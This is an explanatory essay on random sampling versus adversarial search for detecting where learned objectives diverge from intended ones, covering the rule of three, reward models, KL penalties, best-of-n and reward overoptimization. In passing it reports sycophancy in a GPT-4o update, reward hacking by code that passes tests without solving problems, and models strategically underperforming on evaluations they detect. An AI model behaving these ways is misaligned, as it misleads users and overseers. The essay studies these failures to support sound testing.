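# Adversarial search versus random sampling for finding where learned and intended objectives disagree

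## Learned objectives, intended objectives and two ways to compare them

Adversarial search and random sampling are two ways of testing whether a machine-learning system does what its designers want. In *random sampling*, the tester draws cases independently from a set of typical ones, has someone judge what the system does with each, and counts the mistakes. In *adversarial search*, the tester chooses cases, by hand or with an algorithm, to make mistakes more likely, even if the cases are unusual. The two methods can give very different results for the same system. A spam filter might misclassify only one ordinary email in ten thousand, yet let through every message from a spammer who has found a way to evade it.

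Both methods compare two standards. The *intended objective* is what the designers want, as a sufficiently careful person would judge it case by case. The *learned objective* is the standard the trained system applies. Designers can seldom write the intended objective down as a rule, so they train the system on examples. Because the set of examples is finite, the two standards can differ on cases the examples do not cover. A *disagreement* is a case where the two standards lead to materially different verdicts.

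### Three forms of learned objective

A classifier sorts inputs into categories, and its learned objective is its verdict. According to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*, Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. The learned and intended objectives disagree when a forged bank notice reaches the inbox or a hospital appointment lands in the spam folder. Only the forged notice counts towards the *false negative rate*, the share of bad cases that a classifier passes as acceptable. On Google's figures that rate is below 0.1%, which could still mean about ten thousand unwanted messages a minute. The figures do not cover legitimate mail that the filter wrongly blocks.

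A *reward model* produces a score instead of a category. Developers train it on human comparisons to score responses, then use the scores to train another model, such as a chatbot. The learned objective is the score, which can differ from what the designers intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward signal meant to encourage a playful, "nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the signal tended to score answers containing those words above answers to the same problem without them.

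An agent takes a series of actions in an environment rather than outputting a verdict or score, so its learned objective is the goal that best describes its behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran, quite skilfully, to the end of the level. They call the goal that an agent appears to pursue its "behavioral objective", and in this case they identified it as moving right. They inferred this from the agent's behaviour, which at first fitted "go to the tall wall at the end" equally well, and they needed further experiments to favour one description over the other.

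The coin and goblin failures had different causes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses *goal misspecification* for cases where the goal developers give a system is an imperfect proxy for the one they intend, and *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where the system draws an incorrect general lesson from its training data. The goblins began as misspecification, since the reward itself favoured them. In the coin game the reward was correct, but the agent never trained on a level where the coin was anywhere but the right-hand end.

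### Training a reward model, and training against it

Developers use reward models both to score answers and as a target for training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A language model first learns to imitate good answers. People then compare pairs of its answers, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer. In one example, the question is who the South African president is. One answer reads "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and advises the reader to check a recent source. The person preferred the second answer.

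The reward model assigns each response a score, r, and a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns a difference in scores into a predicted choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. If A scores one point higher, its chance is about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Adding ten points to every answer to a question would change no prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between scores. A score therefore has no meaning by itself.

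The data record which answer people preferred, but not why. The Ramaphosa answer was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious, so a reward model that had learned to favor length would predict this choice just as well as one that had learned to favor correctness. Many comparisons together narrow the possibilities, but they do not rule out every feature that correlates with quality in the answers people compared.

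In the next stage the scores become the training target. The language model is now called the *policy*, a term for anything that assigns probabilities to possible actions, in this case responses. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Since the policy might come to exploit weaknesses in the reward model, developers usually subtract a penalty, and the policy is trained to maximise

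average learned score − τ × KL divergence

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. *KL divergence* measures how far the optimised policy has moved from the *base policy*, the one that existed before optimisation. For each response that the new policy writes, take the natural logarithm of how many times more probable it has become, and average over responses. The unit is the nat, and a policy that has not changed scores zero.

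*Best-of-n* is a simpler way to use a reward model and does not change the policy. The developer draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest learned score.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two sources of reward now used in addition to human comparisons. In the first, used mostly in mathematics and coding, a program checks the answer. In the second, a language model marks each response against a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria. Program checks remove much of the guesswork about correctness, but they do not measure style or length, which developers may also care about. Rubric scores depend heavily on the model that does the marking.

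### The overseer

A tester needs some access to the intended objective to recognise a disagreement. The *overseer* is the person, panel or stronger model whose judgement stands in for that objective. Researchers usually assume that the overseer can judge any single case correctly but cannot check every case that arises in deployment. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), a Redwood Research study that trained a classifier to catch injuries in fiction, gives rough figures for this limit. People might examine a few tens of thousands of outputs during training, but could hardly examine the hundreds of millions that a deployed system produces.

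*Learning with catastrophes* (2016), an early statement of the problem by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, assumes that the overseer cannot step in while the system is acting, because waiting for an engineer to review each move would take too long. But during training, the overseer may judge any record of observations and actions, including invented ones. Adversarial search relies on this because it needs judgments about situations that may never have occurred.

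It is generous to assume that the overseer judges correctly. Christiano pointed out that a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a human judge, and proposed using a team of humans and AI more competent than the system under test as the overseer. A milder version of this problem has already occurred with ordinary chatbots. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began to withdraw it within days. One of the new reward signals came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, so collecting ratings from more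 users would probably have repeated the mistake and made OpenAI more confident in the result.

Experimenters often replace the human overseer with a *gold reward*, a stronger scoring model that they treat as the intended objective, because they can query it as often as they like. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a large model to predict which of two stories Reddit users had voted higher. It matched the votes on 79% of unseen pairs. They then trained smaller judges to reproduce the large model's choices, and used those judges to train story-writing policies. Such experiments measure disagreement with the gold model, which is an imperfect guide to what readers like.

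### Average-case and worst-case performance

The *base distribution* is the distribution of cases that a tester samples at random, before anyone has optimised anything against the learned objective. For a chatbot, it might consist of users' questions and the base policy's answers. *Average-case performance* is how well a system does over such a distribution, with each kind of error weighted by how often it occurs. *Worst-case performance* is how well the system does on the worst case it could meet, however improbable.

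For many uses, average performance matters most. If a story-writing assistant sometimes produces a dull paragraph, its developers can collect the complaints and retrain it, and little harm follows in the meantime. Average performance is not enough when one error can do irreversible damage, because many successes do not make up for it. Christiano defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once, and gave the example of a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian.

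Ziegler and colleagues call the corresponding aim *high-stakes reliability*, meaning that the system should do its ordinary task well on average and never fail catastrophically while in use. Ordinary training does little to secure the second requirement, because a sufficiently rare failure barely affects average performance and may not appear in training at all. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* notes that even billions of samples might not contain one.

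"Worst case" needs some limit, or no system could pass. In Christiano's version, a record counts as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible enough that its designers could reasonably expect it to cope. The overseer must judge which observations are plausible, and a searcher who ignores this limit can produce failures from which the designers learn very little.

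### Benign and malign failures

In 2018 Christiano also distinguished between *benign* and *malign* failures. A system fails benignly when it meets a situation it does not know how to handle, becomes confused and performs poorly. Its behaviour may be erratic, or an attacker may exploit it for some purpose. A system fails malignly when it continues to act competently but in pursuit of an unintended goal. An agent that gets stuck against an obstacle has failed benignly, while the agent that ran past the coin is a toy example of malign failure. Christiano thought it was neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case. Malign failures worried him more because they systematically favour the system's goals over people's, though he also thought they were less likely and might be avoidable even in the worst case.

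He admitted that the line can blur, and his example applies directly to reward models. In it, a system predicts what a person wants, slightly wrongly, and then searches all strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. The error in the prediction is only confusion, but the search competently pursues the wrong target.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured something close to this distinction. They put the same questions to a model many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into bias, the part that recurs in the same direction, and variance, the part that changes between attempts. Across the tasks and models they tested, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini, variance made up a larger share of the error the longer a model reasoned or acted. They take this as a sign that future failures will look more like industrial accidents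 than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. These measures match Christiano's terms only loosely, because a model can repeat a wrong answer out of ignorance rather than because it has a wrong goal, and repeated attempts at standard test questions reveal little about a wrong goal that appears only in rare circumstances.

### A one-in-a-million example

Where two standards disagree matters as well as how often. Raychev and colleagues compared two kinds of story judge. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories than judges that answered at once. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained against the judges that answered at once reached higher peak ratings from the gold model. The researchers had also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so the result does not isolate the effect of reasoning. It does show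 that a judge that agrees with the gold model more often on a fixed set can be a worse training target.

Suppose a chatbot receives a medical question, and a small set of its possible responses cite, in fluent and convincing detail, a clinical trial that never took place. The base policy writes a response from this set with probability one in a million. The reward model gives the responses in the set its highest score, but the overseer would call any of them bad after reading it. The learned and intended objectives agree on all other responses.

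A tester who draws an ordinary number of responses from the base policy will almost certainly see none from the set. Sampling gives an upper bound, with some stated confidence, on the fraction of the base distribution that disagreements make up. In this example the bound would be true, but it would apply only to the base policy and would not identify the responses in the set.

A tester who searches for responses with unusually high scores might find one of the invented trials quite soon, because seeking higher scores leads toward them. A case found this way proves that a disagreement exists, and the overseer can inspect it, but it doesn't show how rarely the base policy would have produced it. Whether a search fails to find a case depends on the searcher's skill and budget, and Christiano expected that any adversary would miss some failures. Ziegler and colleagues therefore proposed two substitutes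 for measuring very low failure rates directly: the share of failures on a set of cases that adversaries had built to cause them, and the effort needed to find a new failure. Both describe how well a system withstands a particular kind of attack.

Two further techniques build on search. *Importance sampling* draws cases from a distribution that favours failures, then weights the results to estimate the true failure rate. *Adversarial training* repeatedly searches for failures and retrains the system on them, in the hope of removing the disagreement.

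## What agreement on a random sample establishes

Suppose a tester draws n responses at random from the base distribution, the overseer reads every one, and none is a disagreement. The true rate of disagreement, p, may still be above zero, just as an operation may sometimes kill even if a surgeon has performed it fifty times without a death.

### The rule of three

A single independent draw misses the disagreements with probability 1 − p, so n draws all miss them with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean sample becomes. To find the highest rate that a clean sample leaves reasonably plausible, the tester sets this probability to 5% and solves for p:

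(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. After 3,000 draws with no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is below about one in a thousand. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If the sample contains one failure, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/n.

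Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The standard reference is a 1983 medical article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* A drug-safety article, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper limit on the risk of such an injury still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series.

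The 95% means that if the true rate is above 3/n, a clean sample turns up less than one time in twenty, so a tester who follows the rule will rarely pass a system that exceeds that limit. It does not mean the rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/n, because that probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before sampling.

In Hanley and Lippman-Hand's own example, an old contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan, causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000. Doctors give a new agent to 167 patients and see no reaction. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the new agent's risk at 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, reworked the case for someone who already expected the two agents to be about equally risky. After the 167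 patients, that person could be 95% sure that the new agent's risk was below 0.11%. But this limit depends heavily on the person's starting opinion, and even the starting opinions that statisticians usually regard as neutral gave very different limits. Someone testing a new kind of AI system may have no comparable older system on which to base a starting opinion, which is a reason to report the cruder limit from the rule of three.

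### A guarantee that needs no theory of failure

The derivation doesn't depend on how the system works, so three thousand clean draws give the same limit for a spam filter, a reward model or a game-playing agent, however large or opaque it is. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls such guarantees distribution-free, meaning they assume nothing about the shape of the data.

The tester also does not have to guess what might go wrong. Someone who searches a chatbot's answers for invented clinical trials may find them but miss a tendency to confuse adult and child doses. A random sample of its medical answers covers both, along with failures nobody has imagined, each in proportion to how often it occurs. This is the best argument for random sampling. No adversarial search has the same advantage, because the searcher or the algorithm determines which inputs are tested.

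Random sampling also needs relatively few prompts to detect common failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a system with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of passing a test of 299 prompts. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520. Kaur wrote the paper partly to counter the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. For harms this frequent, a clean result on AdvBench is stronger evidence than a single observed failure would be.

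### Rates too low to see

Sampling works much less well for the chatbot that invents a clinical trial once in a million responses. The probability that 100,000 randomly sampled responses contain no invented trial is (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 90%. (Redwood Research's random test of its injury classifier was about this size, at 100,033 snippets.) After a clean result, the tester can state an upper limit of 3 in 100,000 on the failure rate. That limit is correct but thirty times higher than the actual rate. Over a hundred million responses, it would allow for 3,000 invented trials when the expected number is 100.

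Bringing the limit down to one in a million requires about three million clean draws. At a minute each, reading them would take one person about 25 years of full-time work. The effort would probably fail anyway, because the chatbot's true rate is one in a million. Three million responses would contain three invented trials on average, and would contain none only 5% of the time. To have a good chance of passing, a system needs a true error rate considerably below the limit being tested.

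The chance of a clean sample at various rates is as follows.

| True failure rate | 10,000 draws | 100,000 draws | 3 million draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | under 0.01% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 37% | practically 0 |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 90% | 5% |
| 1 in ten million | 99.9% | 99% | 74% |

In 10,000 random draws, a system that fails once in 100,000 cases and one that fails once in ten million will both usually show no failures, although the second is a hundred times safer. It takes about 300,000 draws before the worse system will probably fail at least once. Smaller improvements are even harder to detect. Kaur considers a developer who halves a harm rate from 0.1% to 0.05%, the size of reduction that safety reports most often claim. On 520 prompts, the old system has a 59% chance of producing no harmful results and the new one a 77% chance, so a clean result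 is weak evidence of which system was tested.

### When the overseer makes mistakes

These figures assume an overseer who is always right. Feng and colleagues give the correction for one who is not. If the overseer flags a share s of the true failures and wrongly flags a share f of the good responses, then

observed failure rate = f + (s − f) × p

Suppose the overseer is careful, catching 95% of invented trials and wrongly flagging one good response in a thousand. Of the chatbot's three million responses, the overseer will flag about 3,000 good ones and about three bad ones. The observed rate of bad responses is then 0.1%, and a perfect chatbot's would be the same to within one part in a thousand.

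In principle the tester can subtract the false alarms. Feng and colleagues use a language model as the judge, estimate its s and f on a small set of human-labelled responses, and adjust the pass mark for the uncertainty in both estimates. One of their simulations had 100 human labels, 10,000 judged responses and a tolerated failure rate of 25%. The method breaks down at a failure rate of one in a million, because the tester would need to know f to within about one in a million. When f is one in a thousand, that takes roughly a billion labelled good responses. Feng and colleagues found that lower true failure rates require a better judge, and warned that their approximations may be less precise when failures are rare.

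A more practical remedy is to read the flagged cases again. Three thousand responses are few enough to reread carefully, and doing so should remove most of the false alarms. It won't find the failures that the overseer passed as acceptable. If no failure is confirmed in n draws, the sample limits s × p, so the limit on p is 3/(s × n). An overseer who misses half the failures doubles the limit. A hurried reader who never looks up a citation might catch one invented trial in a hundred, and then three million clean draws give the same limit as thirty thousand checked by an overseer who catches every failure.

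Winkler and colleagues became interested in the subject through a case of this kind. The newborn daughter of one of them, Smith, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for genetic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affected about one baby in 250,000. Those results still allow a false-alarm rate of up to one in 4,300, so false alarms could easily be much more common than the disorder. Using their best estimate of the false-alarm rate, one in 14,000, they calculated a 5.3% probability that she had the disorder. A doctor who assumed the rate was zero because no false alarm had yet occurred would have been certain that she had it.

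The same thing happens to AI benchmarks. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, studied ImageNet, a collection of photographs with one label each. Two teams had earlier had its 50,000 test images relabelled, and according to the more thorough relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Guo then took the 1,892 images on which 66 classifiers all disagreed with the original label. Among those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label. Only 11% were the kind of image a search for hard images is meant to find, a correctly labelled photograph of a single object that no classifier could name. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for language models, where mislabelled or badly written questions caused most of the apparent errors on most of the benchmarks examined. After the researchers cleaned the benchmarks, almost every model still made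 mistakes on almost every one.

### The conditions of the certificate

A clean sample works as a certificate, and like other certificates it has conditions.

The draws must be independent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) generated 9,000 responses from each model, using 90 prompts. That is enough to measure how often a model fails on those 90 prompts. But where failure depends mainly on the prompt, the sample is closer to 90 independent draws than 9,000, and the rule of three would give an upper limit on the failure rate of about 3% instead of 0.03%.

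Results from a random sample apply only to the system that was sampled. Further training produces a different system, and a new system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) may do so too. Even if OpenAI had drawn a very large sample from the earlier GPT-4o and found no flattery, that would have set no upper bound on how often the version that replaced it would flatter users.

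Cases in use must come from the same distribution as cases in the test. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on a protocol for evaluating AI, applies this condition unusually strictly. Its evaluator raised no false alarms on 20 components that should not have triggered it, which puts an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. The paper limits this claim to components sampled in the same way and gives no guarantee for new kinds. Spammers deliberately break the condition when they rewrite a message until it gets through. The system being tested can also break it. Kaur notes that models can strategically underperform on evaluations they detect, which makes their behaviour in the test a poor guide to their behaviour elsewhere. Training a policy against a reward model also changes the responses that the reward model has to score, even if users keep asking the same questions.

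Finally, the tester must not have used the same test set to choose the system. If twenty candidate systems each have a true failure rate of 3/n, each has a 5% chance of a clean result on n fresh draws, but the chance that at least one gets a clean result is 64%. A developer who picks that one and quotes the rule of three will be relying on a result that was due to luck. The developer can fix this by testing the chosen system on fresh draws, or by quoting a higher upper limit on the failure rate, about 6/n for twenty candidates. Feng and colleagues apply the same rule to the overseer, requiring testers to choose a judge on separate data from the data they use for the certificate.

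### Rare sets that are easy to reach

Even when every condition holds, the certificate covers only how often random draws land on a disagreement, not how hard it is to find one deliberately. A lock with ten dials has ten billion combinations, so a random guess has a one in ten billion chance of opening it. If each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most a hundred tries. A learned objective often gives similar feedback, because its score changes a little with each small change to the input, and a searcher can use those changes to decide which way to go.

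*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), first circulated as *Adversarial Spheres*, demonstrated this on a task with indisputable right answers. A neural network had to decide which of two spheres a point lay on. The spheres were in 500 dimensions, one inside the other, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million random points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones, half from each sphere. By the rule of three, its error rate was below about 1.5 in ten million.

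They then searched for errors with an algorithm that started from a random point and took up to 1,000 small steps, each in the direction that most increased the network's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is. After every step, the algorithm moved the point back onto its own sphere, so the right answer never changed and the point remained a legitimate member of the data. The search found errors, which on the inner sphere were an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points. The two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart, so each sampled point has a lot of space around it that no other sample comes near.

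Gilmer and colleagues proved that on these spheres any classifier with a small but appreciable error rate must have errors close to most points. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates on the inner sphere add up to 1, so each coordinate is usually tiny, around 0.045. Nearly the whole sphere therefore lies close to the equator, whichever direction is taken as north. Errors are furthest from the average point when they form a single cap around a pole. But a cap that holds 1% of the sphere reaches to within about 0.10 of the equator, so a typical point is only about 0.10 from an error. Shrinking the cap to one ten-millionth of the sphere makes the error rate 100,000 times lower but only slightly more than doubles that distance, to about 0.23.

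The researchers also trained a simpler network whose behaviour depends on 500 numbers. It is right on every input only if all 500 lie within a certain range. After training on a million points, it too made no errors on 20 million random ones, although 325 of the numbers were outside the range. The wrong numbers averaged out on ordinary points. The researchers calculated an error rate of about 10^−20, which is too low to measure by sampling, but there were still errors that a search could find. With 50 million training points, the same network got all 500 numbers right. In another run, they started it from a perfect solution and continued ordinary training. The average loss went down, but within 1,000 steps a search could find errors again.

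In 2018 this geometry seemed a possible explanation for adversarial examples in general, which are images altered so slightly that people see no important change but classifiers get them wrong. Gilmer and colleagues were cautious because geometry alone could not explain why a network's errors on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, were so close to ordinary images. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the data and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from ordinary images. An actual network had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but its errors were at a distance of only 1.3.

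Later work has mostly gone against the general explanation. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that gives a nearly perfect classifier for the same two spheres, even under attack, from a modest amount of data. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) tested the geometric argument on real datasets and found that geometry was not the only reason existing classifiers are weak. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) used better estimates and reported strong evidence that geometry is not even the main cause on the image benchmarks studied. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) shows that a robust classifier can exist even on a high-dimensional sphere if each class keeps to a small region of it. A recent textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), concludes that high-dimensional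 geometry likely does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

The original measurement still holds: the network passed 20 million random tests but had errors close to ordinary points. The later results are fairly encouraging for image classifiers, because if their errors lie closer to ordinary images than geometry requires, better training might move those errors further away.

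## How optimisation makes rare disagreements common

Gilmer and colleagues were looking for errors. A developer who optimises a chatbot against a reward model wants good answers but uses a similar procedure, producing candidates and moving towards the ones that score higher. If some bad responses score higher than the good ones, the developer moves towards the bad responses too. How common these responses become depends on how rare they were at the start and how hard the developer optimises.

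### A limit on the increase

Let e be the probability that the base policy writes a response from some bad set, such as the answers that cite invented clinical trials. Suppose the developer changes the policy, but no response becomes more than C times likelier than it was. The new probability of the bad set is the sum of the new probabilities of its members, and each of those is at most C times the old one. So

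new probability of the bad set ≤ C × e

This is the *change-of-distribution bound*. Like the rule of three, it requires no knowledge of how the reward model works or which responses are bad. If C is 100, a one-in-a-million set of responses can appear at most once per 10,000 responses on average, even if the reward model scores that set above everything else.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, gives the example of a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. Someone who picks at random will very probably be fine, but someone who picks the apple that scores highest on a flawed test might end up choosing from only bad ones. The survey uses this example to discuss the *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of a base distribution, and the formula in *Parametrically Retargetable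 Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shows that this makes no option more than 1/q times likelier. Drawing from the top 1% therefore gives C = 100. The developer needs to trust the base distribution as a whole, but not every option in it. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from, and random sampling is part of an answer, because a clean sample puts an upper limit on e.

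### The one-in-a-million response under best-of-n

For best-of-n, C is n. The procedure can choose a response only if it appears among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times the response's base probability.

In the medical example the invented trials have the highest score of all, so best-of-n picks one whenever at least one of the n draws contains one. All n draws miss the set with probability (1 − e)^n, which is also a tester's chance of a clean sample of that size. Hence

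probability of picking a bad response = 1 − (1 − e)^n

If one answer in a million cites an invented trial, the chance that a random sample contains at least one such answer is 0.1% for 1,000 answers and 63% for 1,000,000. When the reward model is used to select the best answer from a sample that contains one, the answer with the invented trial will score highest and be selected.

Few developers would sample a million responses to one question. At practical values of n, best-of-n is a fairly weak optimiser, and a low base rate of disagreement is still informative.

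### What a KL budget allows

Reinforcement learning usually doesn't limit C. Developers instead restrain the policy by limiting its KL divergence from the original, which is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of the factor by which each response's probability has changed. This average can stay small even when a few responses become enormously more likely.

The worst case is easy to calculate. To raise the bad set from e to some larger share q as cheaply as possible, a policy scales up every bad response by the same factor, q/e, and scales down all the others by (1 − q)/(1 − e). The divergence is then

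KL = q ln(q/e) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − e))

If e is one in a million and the budget is one nat, the bad set's share q can rise to about 9.5%. At q = 0.095, the first term is 0.095 × ln 95,000, or 1.089, and the second is very nearly 0.905 × ln 0.905, or −0.090. They add up to 0.999, just within the budget. One nat is therefore enough to make the bad set about 95,000 times more common.

Best-of-n also moves the policy away from the base policy. If a response scores higher than a fraction u of the base policy's responses and ties are negligible, best-of-n makes it n × u^(n−1) times more likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the chosen responses gives the KL divergence, ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. The table compares the share of invented trials that best-of-n produces with the largest share that any policy could produce at the same KL divergence.

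| n | KL divergence | Bad responses under best-of-n | Most that the same KL allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 nats | 0.001% | 13% |
| 100 | 3.6 nats | 0.01% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 0.1% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 nats | 1.0% | 64% |
| 100,000 | 10.5 nats | 9.5% | 80% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 nats | 63% | 94% |

Two policies can both have a KL divergence of 5.9 nats from the base policy, yet one invents a trial in one of every thousand answers and the other in nearly half. A developer can't tell from the KL divergence alone which of these policies resulted from training.

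Other penalties give tighter limits. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), a study of planners that optimise learned rewards, cites a result by Huang and colleagues that a penalty on chi-squared divergence gives guarantees that a KL penalty cannot. Chi-squared divergence depends on the average increase in the likelihood of responses, whereas KL depends on the average of the increase's logarithm. If the new policy's responses have become A times likelier on average, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the bad set's share of responses to √(A × e). A KL divergence of one nat means that the geometric mean of the increases is 2.7. If their ordinary average were 2.7, invented trials could make up at most 0.16% of responses instead of 9.5%. Chi-squared divergence squares the increases, so making a response 95,000 times likelier adds a very large penalty.

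### Weakening the penalty

When developers subtract τ × KL from the average score, the best policy multiplies each response's base probability by exp(score/τ), then rescales the results to add up to one. A small change in τ can have an abrupt effect. Suppose responses that cite the invented trials score two points above all others, which tie. At τ = 0.2, they become about 22,000 times likelier relative to the rest and make up 2.2% of responses. At τ = 0.1, the factor is 485 million and they make up 99.8%. A developer who saw an occasional invented citation at τ = 0.2 would have had little warning of this jump.

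*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) illustrates the same formula with four possible states of different value. A moderate level of optimisation makes the two best states more likely, while ten times that level makes only the best one more likely.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that pass/fail rewards behave differently. On any one prompt, the share of wrong answers among those that pass stays the same as in the base policy, because every passing response has the same score and the formula multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor. Suppose a model solves a programming problem honestly in 10% of attempts, and in one attempt in a million writes code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Even unlimited optimisation raises this cheating to only about one in 100,000. The danger is greatest on problems the model can hardly solve. If honest solutions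 are also one in a million, half of the responses that pass will be cheating.

Real training does not follow the formula prompt by prompt, because all prompts share one set of parameters. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) worked out when the share of accepted errors grows. One cause is that the same change that makes correct answers more likely than rejected ones can also favour accepted errors over correct answers. In their language-model experiment, the reward from an automatic checker rose while correctness fell. They also found that the KL penalty limits the rate of accepted errors relative to the base policy's rate, but doesn't determine whether the rate rises or falls, because the penalty contains no information about which accepted answers are correct.

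### Measurements with a gold reward

The calculations so far give worst cases. Finding out what usually happens requires optimising against a learned objective while measuring the intended one, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold reward, to stand in for the intended objective. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they labelled the one it scored higher as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for validation, trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, and then optimised a policy against each of these smaller models.

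The gold reward rose at first and later fell, although the learned score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that two formulas described the gold reward well:

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each reward model, with α governing the early rise and β the later decline. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The decline is slower under reinforcement learning, where the gain reaches zero when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then accurately predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

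Training the reward models on more data gave higher gold rewards and a smaller decline, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons they did barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation and reached its peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same damage. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is a poor measure for comparing methods, because a policy can change a great deal without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially while adding little KL. In their runs, a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early, though they suspected this depended on their settings.

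*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports similar declines at high KL for direct preference optimisation and related methods, which train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The decline therefore does not require an explicit score to exploit.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

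In their model, each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a fraction p of all responses relevant. They prove that no method of learning from the comparisons can beat

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The K part comes from a standard inequality. The average of any quantity under a new policy is at most K, the KL divergence from the old policy, plus the logarithm of the average of that quantity's exponential under the old policy. We can apply this to t × (reward − mean reward) for any positive t. Because rewards are normal, the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2, so the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is tightest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This is the square-root rise that Gao and colleagues had measured.

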